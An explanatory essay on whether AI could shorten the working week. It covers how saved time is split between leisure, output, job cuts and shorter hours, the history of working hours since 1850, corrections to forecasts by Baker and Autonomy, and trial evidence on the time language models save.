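# Could AI Shorten the Working Week? Automated Mental Work, Saved Time and Who Gets It

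## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could shorten the working week rests on two claims. The first is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do much of the routine mental work in offices. The second is that the time saved could become free time for the people who now do that work.

People with different interests have made the argument. The British think tank Autonomy made it in November 2023 and added that a shorter week would take concerted political action, according to Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*. Schor (2025), an economist and sociologist who studies working time, wrote that the threat AI poses to human labour could be a blessing in disguise. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and so has a product to sell, proposed in 2026 that governments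 encourage trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or drop in output, as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The hope is older than computers. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a 15-hour week within a hundred years, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

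Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, argues only that a surge in productivity need not destroy jobs, because a country can shorten its working weeks and years. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, has predicted that a working week of four or even three and a half days will arrive within a few decades. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, thinks such predictions are almost certainly wrong. Schawbel accepts that AI saves time and that shorter weeks can work well, but argues that a company whose staff can now process three reports in the time two used to take will give them a fourth. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise questions the common perception that using language models must reduce human effort. Most of the disagreement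 is therefore about what happens to the time AI saves.

### Drudgery, models and agents

Mental drudgery is routine mental work that people find tedious. A clerk copies a policy number, a date and a garage's address from an email into a claim form. An assistant summarizes a twenty-page medical report in half a page for the file. A secretary writes the same letter asking for a missing receipt for the thirtieth time that month, changing only the name.

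Economists have a category close to tedious mental work, which they call "routine cognitive" tasks. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) recounts how earlier information technology automated some of them. But the economists' category ignores whether people mind doing the work, and some people enjoy routine tasks such as clearing an inbox. A lot of tedious work also isn't routine, such as searching a badly drafted contract for the one clause that matters.

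A large language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and can then read, write, code and carry out instructions. In *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, Askitas (2025) explains to economists that a language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it, much as a forecasting model predicts the next figure in a series from earlier figures. Askitas says good prediction is enough for tasks such as summarising a document or drafting an introductory paragraph. Current models can do much more than this.

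An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, using software tools. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a similar definition, describing a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals. An agent leaves the person less to do than a plain language model does. With a plain language model, the clerk opens the email, pastes the medical report into a chat window, reads the summary and copies it into the file. An agent can open the mailbox, find the report, summarise it, fill in the form and leave a draft letter for approval. The clerk then only has to give the instructions and check the work, although checking five steps that happened out of sight may take longer than checking one.

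### Output, paid hours and hours worked

Productivity is output per hour worked, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes as labour productivity. A clerk who settles 80 insurance claims in 40 hours has a productivity of two claims an hour. Her productivity rises if she settles more claims in the same hours or the same 80 claims in fewer hours.

The hours in the ratio can be paid hours or hours actually worked. Paid hours are all the hours an employer pays for, including paid holidays and sick leave but not unpaid overtime, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Hours of work* (2022) explains. Hours actually worked exclude paid leave and, under the definition in the OECD's *Hours worked*, include unpaid overtime. BLS's *Labor Productivity Hours Data Information* describes how the bureau starts with employers' figures for paid hours and removes leave before it measures productivity,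 since employees produce nothing while on leave.

Paid hours and hours actually worked can change separately. If a salaried clerk has been finishing letters at home on Sunday evenings, and a language model saves her enough time that she no longer needs to, her hours actually worked fall but her paid hours stay the same.

Hours actually worked also include some time in which no work happens. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' draft *Resolution concerning the measurement of working time* (2008), which proposed international rules for these statistics, counts tea breaks and time spent waiting at a desk while the internet is down. A report to the same conference acknowledges that working time "does not reflect the intensity or efficiency of time spent on work". Most statistics will record a full day's work for an employee who finishes at three and reads the news until five.

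### A faster task, a smaller job, a shorter week

Discussions of AI and working time often treat three different results as one: a task takes less time, a job takes less time, and a person works fewer hours. The example of an imaginary insurance clerk shows how much these results can differ.

Her employer pays her for 40 hours a week, in which she settles 80 claims. She spends 16 of those hours on drudgery (entering forms, summarising reports and writing standard letters) and the other 24 on phone calls, disputed cases and meetings. With a language model, the drudgery takes nine hours, a gross time saving of seven. She spends another two hours writing instructions for the model and checking and correcting its work, so the net time saving is five hours.

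The tasks she shares with the model now take 11 hours instead of 16, a fall of about 31%. Her job as a whole now takes 35 hours instead of 40, a fall of 12.5%. Her working week is still 40 hours because her contract requires it.

The time saved by speeding up a task depends on how much of the working week the task takes up. Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, point out that researchers have often weighted those tasks by importance or frequency because they lacked data on time. Neither is a good substitute. A professor may spend much of the week on email that matters little to the job. Answering a phone call and analysing a data set might each happen once a day, but the analysis takes far longer. We can therefore infer little about hours from a claim that AI can do half the tasks in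 an occupation until someone has estimated how long each task takes.

The clerk, her manager, a union or a legislature has to decide whether 35 hours of work becomes a 35-hour week, because no such calculation can settle it.

### Where five saved hours can go

The clerk's five saved hours have five main possible uses. She can be idle at work, which economists call on-the-job leisure. She can also do other tasks or settle more claims. Her employer can settle the same number of claims with a smaller staff, or keep the staff and shorten their week. The hours will probably be split among several of these uses, but each is easier to follow separately.

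The figures below are for the clerk and seven colleagues, who each save five hours. Each person saves only an eighth of a job, so the effect on staffing shows only when the team's savings are added together.

| Where the saved hours go | Clerks | Paid hours each | Claims settled by the team | Claims per paid hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model arrives | 8 | 40 | 640 | 2.0 |
| On-the-job leisure | 8 | 40 | 640 | 2.0 |
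| Other tasks | 8 | 40 | 640, plus the other work | 2.0 |
| More output | 8 | 40 | 731 | 2.3 |
| Smaller staff | 7 | 40 | 640 | 2.3 |
| Shorter week | 8 | 35 | 640 | 2.3 |

With on-the-job leisure, the clerk gains and her employer gets nothing for the price of the software. She can work more slowly or chat with a colleague, but she can't collect her children from school, and the arrangement lasts only until her manager notices. Measured productivity doesn't change. Researchers at the European Central Bank have warned that saved time raises productivity only if workers use it to produce more, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). That is true as long as hours stay fixed, but producing the same output in a shorter week would also raise productivity.

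*Whose Time Is It Anyway?* (2026), from the consulting firm Korn Ferry, tells the story of Sarah, an employee who is good with AI, finishes her week's projects early and asks to stay home on Friday. Her boss would prefer that she take on other tasks, such as learning new skills, researching competitors or helping with a colleague's project. The employer gains most from this, and the colleague gains something. The insurance clerk would also gain if the new work taught her something or bored her less. But if five hours of angry phone calls replaced five hours of form-filling, the clerk's week would be harder for the same number of hours. This is called work intensification, which means more tasks or a faster pace within the same paid hours.

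If she settles more claims, she gets through about 91 a week, 11 more than before. Her employer gains if there are more claims to settle, which requires a backlog or new customers. Customers gain from faster payment, and perhaps from lower premiums if insurers compete on price. The clerk gains only through wage pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as pay. If she earns $1,000 a week, full pass-through would add about $143, while zero pass-through would leave her pay unchanged even though she settles more claims.

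The employer can use the saved time to cut staff. Together, the eight clerks save 40 hours a week, which is one full-time job, so the employer cuts its headcount (the number of people it employs) from eight to seven and saves $1,000 a week. The seven who remain still work 40 hours each. If the imaginary clerk is the one who loses her job, she has 40 free hours a week but no wage. If the firm instead waits for someone to retire and doesn't hire a replacement, the person who loses out is a would-be applicant, because the job is never advertised.

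A shorter week removes as much labour as dismissing one clerk, 40 of the team's 320 hours, but spreads the cut over everyone. Who gains depends on pay. If each clerk keeps her $1,000 for 35 hours, her hourly pay rises from $25 to $28.57 and the whole gain is hers. Her employer still pays $12.50 in wages for each claim, but gives up the $1,000 a week it could have saved by dismissing someone. If the employer cuts pay in line with hours, each clerk takes home $875. Across eight clerks, the firm then saves the same $1,000 as it would from a dismissal, and the clerks have in effect paid for their own free time. The hours could also be taken as holiday, which would give someone who works 46 weeks a year nearly six extra weeks off.

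More output, a smaller staff and a shorter week all have the same productivity figure in the table. If productivity rose after AI arrived, the rise alone would not show which of them had happened.

### The kinds of evidence

Employers often don't know how their employees spend their time. Peter Cappelli, who directs the Center for Human Resources at the Wharton School, told Korn Ferry that "most firms are just guessing right now" about how much of it AI saves. Researchers can estimate the savings more reliably, but every method leaves something out.

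In a randomised trial, researchers use a lottery to choose which clerks get the language model, then compare them with the clerks who didn't get it. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between them very probably comes from the model. It can't be explained by keener or more skilled people choosing to use it. Randomised trials therefore give the best evidence on whether a model speeds up a task. However, most are short, and many take place inside one firm, where contracts and staffing barely change during the trial. They can miss what happens once every competitor has the same software. A trial of a 2023 model also doesn't measure the effects of later models.

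Self-report surveys reach much further because researchers can ask thousands of people in all kinds of occupations how much time AI saves them and what they do with it, including idling. But respondents have to compare their actual week with an imagined one without AI. Some will remember the seven hours the model saved and forget the two they spent checking its output. Memory for hours is unreliable even without AI, and the statisticians' 2008 draft resolution warns of recall errors in figures for hours actually worked.

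A time diary reduces that problem because participants write down what they do during the day or soon after. The same draft recommends diaries for detailed information on all productive activities within a short period. A diary could record both the clerk's Sunday letters and her half-hour with the news. But it usually covers only a few days and doesn't record why she spent them as she did.

Administrative records, such as payroll and tax files, can cover whole workforces for years and don't rely on anyone's memory. They would show the dismissed clerk, and payroll would normally show the 35-hour contract. On-the-job leisure and unpaid overtime would not appear, because payroll records only paid hours. These files rarely identify who uses AI, so researchers often use AI exposure instead, an estimate of how far AI could do or assist the tasks of an occupation. Exposure doesn't measure actual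 use, so a result based on it may cover some occupations where people have hardly used AI.

Difference-in-differences can be used with data from any of these sources when access to AI was not assigned at random. It compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose the average week falls from 40 hours to 38.5 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and from 40 to 39.5 in barely exposed ones. The estimated effect of AI is the extra fall in the exposed group, one hour. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. A slump that hit insurance offices harder than building sites could produce the same one-hour gap even if AI had no effect. If the builders started using AI too, the comparison would miss part of its effect.

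## The case for shorter hours and its arithmetic

The case for a shorter week rests on five premises:

1. Language models and agents can do much of the routine mental work in offices.
2. Output per hour rises when they do it.
3. Workers took part of earlier productivity gains as free time.
4. Many people would like more free time than they have.
5. Choice, bargaining and law set the length of the working week, and nothing in nature fixes it at 40 hours.

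If all five premises hold, a country could use the gains from AI to shorten the week without a fall in output or average income. Predicting that this will happen requires a further premise, that whoever controls the saved time will choose to give it back.

Experiments and surveys can measure how much time the models save, but the claims about past gains, people's wishes and the law rest on a much longer record.

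### Keynes's fifteen hours

Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) during a slump, but his subject was the next hundred years. He estimated that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year, and that capital growing at 2% a year would multiply seven and a half times in a century. He predicted that in a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. Without important wars or important population growth, he thought, the struggle to get enough to live on would be over, or nearly so.

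People work less as they get richer only if at some point they have enough. Keynes therefore distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which are wants for things that lift them above other people. Absolute needs can be satisfied, but he conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. His forecast depends on absolute needs mattering more than relative ones.

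Keynes's 15-hour week was a way of sharing out what little work remained. He expected that people would need some work to be content for a long time to come, and that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would be enough for most of them.

Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds that Keynes correctly predicted the growth in output but not the fall in working hours. American output per head was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The average full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but was still 38.5 hours in 2012.

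The higher output and shorter week that Keynes forecast were also harder to combine than he acknowledged. If the same share of the population worked, output per hour would have to rise about 25-fold for people to produce eight times as much in 15 hours as they had in 47. If Americans reach the eightfold mark in 2029 and then cut their week from 38.5 hours to 15, with output per hour unchanged, they would produce about three times as much per head as in 1929. That is less than the fourfold rise at the bottom of Keynes's range.

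### Hours since 1850

British workers averaged almost 65 hours a week in 1850, according to *Britain isn't post-work* (Bell and Slaughter, 2024). The economic historian Robert Whaples gives two estimates for American factories that year, 65.5 and 69 hours, from nineteenth-century surveys. The best comparable figures for several countries begin in 1870 and come from *The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007). These are estimates of annual hours per worker, so they reflect holidays as well as shorter weeks.

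| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |

The figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 cover all workers, including part-timers. This difference in coverage hardly matters for 1950. Huberman and Minns tried both methods on Denmark and got results 17 hours apart for that year, but 161 hours apart for 2000. Some of the later decline therefore reflects the spread of part-time work rather than a shorter week for full-timers. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) joins the same early figures to another modern series. It has a similar mismatch but still treats the early numbers as a good approximation.

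Working hours fell unevenly. Between 1913 and 1929 the full-time week shrank by nine hours in Britain, ten in the United States and eleven in Germany, to between 46 and 48 hours. Britain's full-time week had barely changed in the four decades before that.

The slowdown also came at different times in different countries. Annual working hours fell by only 64 in the United States between 1973 and 2000, compared with 266 in Britain and 345 in Germany. Bell and Slaughter write that Britain's working week shortened by about 15 minutes a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but that by January 2024 the average had stayed at 32 hours for two decades, except during lockdowns. Economists disagree about why the fall slowed. Friedman's main explanation is that widening inequality held back most families' incomes.

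Hours per worker also don't reflect changes in who works. Gethin and Saez (2026) calculate in *How Much Does the World Work?* that Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of work a week in 1900 and average virtually the same today. Men's hours fell while more women took paid jobs. Bell and Slaughter find that the average British couple works 15% more hours in total than four decades ago. The long decline in hours per worker therefore gave working-age households much less free time than the table suggests.

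### What wages, unions and law contributed

Whaples studied the fall in American hours around the First World War, using data on 274 cities and 118 industries. He attributes about half of the fall to real wages, which rose by more than 18% between 1914 and 1919. Another fifth came from lower immigration, which left employers with fewer people willing to work very long weeks. Growing union membership accounts for about a seventh, and laws and government policy also had a noticeable effect. In a survey of economic historians he published in 1995, more than 80% agreed that economic growth and higher wages were the main reason American factory hours fell before the Great Depression, and about two-thirds rejected the idea that union efforts were the main reason.

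*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) gives organised labour a much larger part in reducing hours. It estimates hours for the whole world since 1800 and finds that most of the reduction took place between 1860 and 1980, as trade unions and working-class parties grew. The timing fits this account but doesn't prove it, because wages also rose a great deal over the same period.

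Europe provides some more direct evidence that politics affected working hours. Huberman and Minns write that Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893 and then passed a series of laws shortening the working week. European governments later required employers to give paid holidays, which the United States never did. Between 1870 and 2000, the number of days off a year rose from 4 to 20 in the United States and from 13 to about 42 in Germany. By 2000, Germany's extra days off accounted for almost half of the gap in annual hours between the two countries.

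The United States came close to a 30-hour legal week in 1933, when the Senate passed a bill by 53 votes to 30, but President Roosevelt withdrew his support. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 instead required employers in the industries it covered to pay time and a half beyond 40 hours. Production workers were already averaging about 37 hours that year because of the Depression, so the act mainly made it more expensive for employers to lengthen the week again.

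Growth probably made shorter hours possible, while politics and bargaining did much to determine how far hours fell. Comparisons between rich countries today support this, because workers with nearly the same productivity work very different hours. Andreescu and colleagues put output per hour at 55 to 60 euros in the United States, Germany and France. Yet the average worker works 1,800 hours a year in the United States, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany, according to the American economist Dean Baker. Gethin and Saez, whose data cover 160 countries, likewise find that national income explains only a small part of the variation in hours, and that regulation and formal employment contracts are the main reasons for shorter hours in rich countries.

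Americans already had fewer days off than Europeans in 1870, and Huberman and Minns doubt that present-day policy explains most of the difference. Copying German labour law might therefore not bring another country's working hours down to Germany's level.

### Who wants more time

The evidence that people want shorter hours depends on what they would have to give up. In a 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, Schawbel asked how many days a week they would work if their pay stayed the same. Four days was the most popular answer at 34%, ahead of five days at 28%. That lead is surprisingly small, given that they would lose no pay by taking the extra day off.

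According to Bell and Slaughter, the best-paid tenth of British workers are more than twice as likely as the worst-paid tenth to want fewer hours even at lower pay, while low earners are far more likely to want extra hours. In *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025) compare the hours Germans work with the hours they want, and calculate that the best length for the German week would be 37 hours. A cap at that level would bring a benefit worth 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, with the largest gains going to groups such as white-collar, college-educated and high-income workers. These gains come from a modest cut in hours, so they don't show that Germans would give up pay for a four-day week.

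A rise in productivity eases the problem because workers can produce the same amount in fewer hours. The size of the rise determines how much time they can take off without reducing output.

### How many hours a productivity gain can buy

Output is productivity multiplied by hours. Write this as Y = P × H, and suppose productivity rises by a share g, from P to P × (1 + g). To produce the same output Y, people now need only H / (1 + g) hours. The fall, as a share of the old hours, is

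1 − 1 / (1 + g) = g / (1 + g).

If output stays the same, hours always fall by a smaller percentage than productivity rises. When productivity doubles, a rise of 100%, people can cut their hours by only 50%. Cutting hours by a share c requires productivity to rise by c / (1 − c).

| Rise in productivity | Fall in hours at the same output | A 40-hour week becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 36.4 hours |
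| 20% | 16.7% | 33.3 hours |
| 25% | 20% | 32 hours |
| 33.3% | 25% | 30 hours |
| 50% | 33.3% | 26.7 hours |
| 100% | 50% | 20 hours |

The insurance clerk who can do 40 hours' work in 35 fits the formula. Her potential output per hour is up by 14.3%, so her hours can fall by 12.5%. OpenAI wants governments to encourage employers to try a 32-hour week with no loss of output, which needs a 25% rise in output per hour.

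These are upper limits, because they assume that people take the whole gain as time and none of it as goods, which they have never done. Andreescu and colleagues find that for each 1% rise in productivity since 1800, hours fell by about 0.15%. They also describe the same result as 35–40% of the long-run gain having gone into time. Productivity rose about 24-fold and hours fell by 35–40%, so output per head rose about 15-fold instead of 24-fold.

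At that historical rate, a one-third rise in productivity would shorten the week by about 4%, from 40 hours to a little over 38, while the formula allows a cut to 30. Andreescu and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a mechanical law, since hours fell only when people organised to reduce them. Still, the figure is a useful check against reading the table as a forecast.

### Baker's example

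In October 2026 Baker used arithmetic of this kind to answer Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who had said in an interview that AI would take away jobs. Baker assumes that 150 million Americans each work 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in all, and that AI raises productivity by a third within a decade. He says the country could then produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 hours per worker. That could mean a 30-hour week with 12 weeks of paid holiday.

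Baker calculates that hours would fall by a third because productivity rose by a third. But the formula gives a cut of only a quarter, to 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker. Productivity would have to rise by 50% to cut hours by a third, to 1,200 per worker.

His point that higher productivity need not destroy jobs still holds after the correction. A working year of 1,350 hours, about what he reports for Germany now, would allow a 30-hour week with seven weeks off. If hours instead stayed at 1,800 a year and output stayed the same, the country would need only 112.5 million workers, and 37.5 million people would lose their jobs.

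The example is only an illustration. Baker calls a one-third rise far more than almost any economist predicts. The example also assumes that Americans would go ten years without any increase in output, and that hourly pay would rise by a third, keeping annual incomes steady.

### Autonomy's forecast for Britain

In November 2023, the think tank Autonomy forecast that by 2033 AI could give 8.8 million people in Great Britain, 28% of the workforce, a 32-hour week with no loss of pay (Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge, 2023). It also forecast that 27.9 million people, or 88%, could work at least 10% fewer hours. The two groups overlap, since the percentages add up to more than 100.

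The main input was a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise productivity by 1.5% a year, according to Hurst (2023), in *Millions could be working a four-day week by 2033 thanks to AI*. The researchers combined it with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. According to Autonomy's *GPT-4(day week)*, they also used long-term projections of British employment and matched each occupation to a measure of AI's reach. They then counted the people in occupations where the projected gain was large enough for a four-day week, and mapped them by local authority. The City of London had the highest share, with more than half its workforce eligible.

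The forecast has an error like Baker's. Garcia and colleagues pair a 20% rise in productivity with a 20% cut in hours, but a 20% rise shortens a 40-hour week only to 33.3 hours. A 32-hour week needs a 25% rise, so some of the 8.8 million would not qualify for one. The error matters less for the larger group, where a 10% rise allows a 9.1% cut.

A gain of 1.5% a year compounds to 16% over ten years, which would allow the average full-time week to fall from 40 hours to about 34.5. Even if Goldman's estimate had come true from the first year, a four-day week would have been possible only in occupations that gained well above the average.

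Garcia and colleagues did not claim that employers would give workers the saved time. Autonomy called the forecast "an opportunity and not a destiny", Computer Weekly reported, and proposed "automation hubs", backed by agreements between unions and industry, to spread the technology and shorten hours at the same time. The forecast's weakest assumption is that what AI could do in an occupation will translate into a rise in that occupation's actual output per hour by a set date. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured the effect of AI on four work activities that occur in all 412 of the country's occupational groups. The institute thinks many workers could gain, but says it can't be sure that such isolated effects will add up to substantial improvements in productivity.

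Three of the forecast's ten years have now passed, and the productivity gain has been slow to appear. In March 2026 Goldman Sachs itself found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, though it found gains of around 30% in two uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). The bank had expected measurable effects on American GDP only from 2027, and later in other countries (Goldman Sachs, *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*). In July 2026, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) still described British productivity growth as "lackluster".

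*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), however, estimates that British job advertisements in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5% below the level expected from hiring patterns before ChatGPT. Like Autonomy, it finds that AI could affect nearly all jobs somewhat and only a minority heavily. If AI caused the shortfall, some employers may have responded by recruiting fewer people rather than by shortening hours, as Autonomy hoped.

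A late surge in productivity is still possible. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, the 2023 model that Autonomy named its report after, so Autonomy may have underestimated the technology while overestimating how quickly workplaces would turn it into output. But a worker whose productivity has not yet changed would now need gains of about 3.2% a year until the end of 2033 to reach the 25% target, more than twice the rate that Autonomy took from Goldman Sachs.

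### Famous predictions and the institutional objection

Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel Prize-winning labour economist, said in April 2023 that "we could move to a four-day week easily" (Prakash, 2023, *AI should make the 4-day work week possible for millions of workers*). He has since stressed that only regulation will let everyone benefit (BetaKit, *How AI stands to dramatically change the future of work*). Jamie Dimon has suggested a week of three and a half or four days, and Gates has floated a two-day week. Cutting the week from five days to two without reducing output would require productivity to rise by 150%.

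Schawbel replied in August 2026 that such people are making predictions about technology when the outcome depends on labour law, union strength, company incentives and the balance of power between employers and employees. He points out that the American standard of 40 hours dates from 1940 and that no federal law to shorten it is in sight. He also notes that the average American week has fallen only from 38 hours in 1950 to 34 today, even though the computer and the internet arrived in that time.

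Schawbel starts in 1950, so he misses the period when hours fell fastest. He names electrification among the technologies that failed to free workers, but Whaples finds that the rapid electrification of factories seems to have helped shorten the week around the First World War. Hours fell sharply then, while wages were rising quickly and workers were in a strong position to bargain.

However, Schawbel and the more careful advocates of a shorter week largely agree about institutions. Baker also blames business interests for blocking shorter hours, and Autonomy asked for union agreements and an industrial strategy. They disagree about how likely the necessary changes are, which a better model can't resolve.

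Schawbel also quotes Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG and argues that businesses can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours. That is true for a firm whose productivity hasn't risen. If productivity has risen enough, the firm can afford full pay for a shorter week, as the insurance clerk's employer could. But a competitor that keeps the 40-hour week and employs fewer people will have lower costs and can cut its prices.

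## How a task given to a model becomes saved time

Whether an employer shortens the week or cuts staff, the saved time has to come from individual tasks. To hand a task to a language model, a person has to choose the task, write instructions, wait, check the result, correct it and pass it on. Each step uses up some of the time the model saves.

### Where the time goes

People lose some time by giving AI the wrong task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved it by hand. The programmer took part in a randomised trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do. The researchers studied recordings of the programmers' screens, which showed how long some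 of the steps took.

Writing instructions takes time because the model doesn't know what the employee knows. An insurance clerk may know that one garage always quotes prices without tax, and she has to tell the model this before it can fill in the form correctly. One programmer in the METR trial knew that a particular line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions, but found it very hard to give the model this kind of knowledge. Repetitive work requires less instruction time per task, since the clerk can write her instructions for the missing-receipt letter once and reuse them all month.

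Programmers in the METR trial spent about 4% of their time waiting when they could use AI. Waits can be longer when recent models work on hard problems. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task in a set of benchmarks. No working time is lost if the employee can do something else useful during the wait, but one programmer in the METR trial spent it on Twitter.

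Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of the programmers' time. Three-quarters of them said they read every line it wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they spent part of their checking time on code they never used.

Passing the work on can also take a colleague's time. After another programmer had reviewed the code, the programmers who wrote it spent an average of another 15 minutes on it if they had been allowed to use AI and nine minutes if they hadn't, though the difference could be due to chance.

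### The saving over a week

For a whole week, the calculation is

net saving = (hours of suitable tasks × share of time removed) − time spent instructing, checking and correcting.

Suitable tasks are those the employee can sensibly give to a model. The last term also includes waiting time if the employee can do nothing else in the meantime.

Suppose an administrator works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them on tasks suitable for a model. Using the model cuts that time by 60%, or 7.2 hours. But she spends 2.7 hours instructing the model and checking and correcting its work, so her net saving is 4.5 hours and her job now takes 35.5 hours. That saves her more than half a day, but a four-day week would require saving eight hours.

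The table shows what would have to change for her to get there.

| What changes | Suitable hours | Share removed | Overhead in hours | Net saving in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 60% | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Half the overhead | 12 | 60% | 1.35 | 5.85 |
| No overhead at all | 12 | 60% | 0 | 7.2 |
| A model that removes more time | 12 | 90% | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Twice as much suitable work | 24 | 60% | 5.4 | 9.0 |
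| A perfect model but half the suitable work | 6 | 100% | 0 | 6.0 |

Even if she never had to check anything, she would save less than eight hours. She would reach eight only if the model removed nearly all the time her suitable tasks take, or if she could hand over many more tasks. Someone with six hours of suitable tasks a week can save at most six hours. Better models raise this cap by making more tasks suitable.

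METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has an example of the same limit. A researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding with an AI agent that makes this work four times as fast, and the other four hours in meetings, which the agent doesn't speed up. The researcher does 16 hours' worth of coding and four hours of meetings, so the day's output is 2.5 times what it would have been without AI.

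That researcher still works eight hours. The day gets shorter if a worker has only four hours' worth of coding to do and stops when it is finished. The coding then takes one hour and the whole day takes five hours instead of eight, a fall of 37.5%. A worker can therefore truthfully report being 2.5 times as productive with a tool that would save only three hours a day on the old workload.

### The early experiments

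Experiments that time a whole task, including the prompting and editing, directly measure the net time saved. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. A randomly chosen half had access to ChatGPT. They took 40% less time on average than those without access, and graders rated their work 18% higher in quality.

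This is strong evidence that even the ChatGPT of early 2023 could speed up a common kind of office work. But the tasks were short and self-contained, and the writers didn't have to deal with mistakes that clients found later. If all 12 of the administrator's suitable hours were like these tasks, a 40% cut would save her 4.8 hours a week.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents doing their ordinary jobs at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, mostly in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. The economists used difference-in-differences to compare agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most,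 while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

A 15% rise in output per hour means about 13% less time for each problem. That is far less than the 40% in the writing experiment, but answering customers is most of a support agent's job. If that work filled a 40-hour week, the assistant would save 5.2 hours, compared with the 4.8 hours the administrator would save from a 40% cut to her 12 hours.

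### METR's trials with programmers

The METR trial in 2025 gave the opposite result. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models available between February and June 2025.

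Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, so a task that would have taken two hours by hand took about two hours and 23 minutes. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts had forecast average cuts of 39% and 38%. Even afterwards, the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

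METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the original trial. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with plausible values ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

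METR's researchers regard these numbers as unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some turned the study down. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed some of the largest savings.

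METR has since tried other methods. In one study, it examined 5,305 records of work that seven of its own staff did with a coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced programmer would have needed to do the same work by hand. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff had spent. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the staff's productivity gain, because they leave out work done without the agent and include some tasks the staff wouldn't have done by hand.

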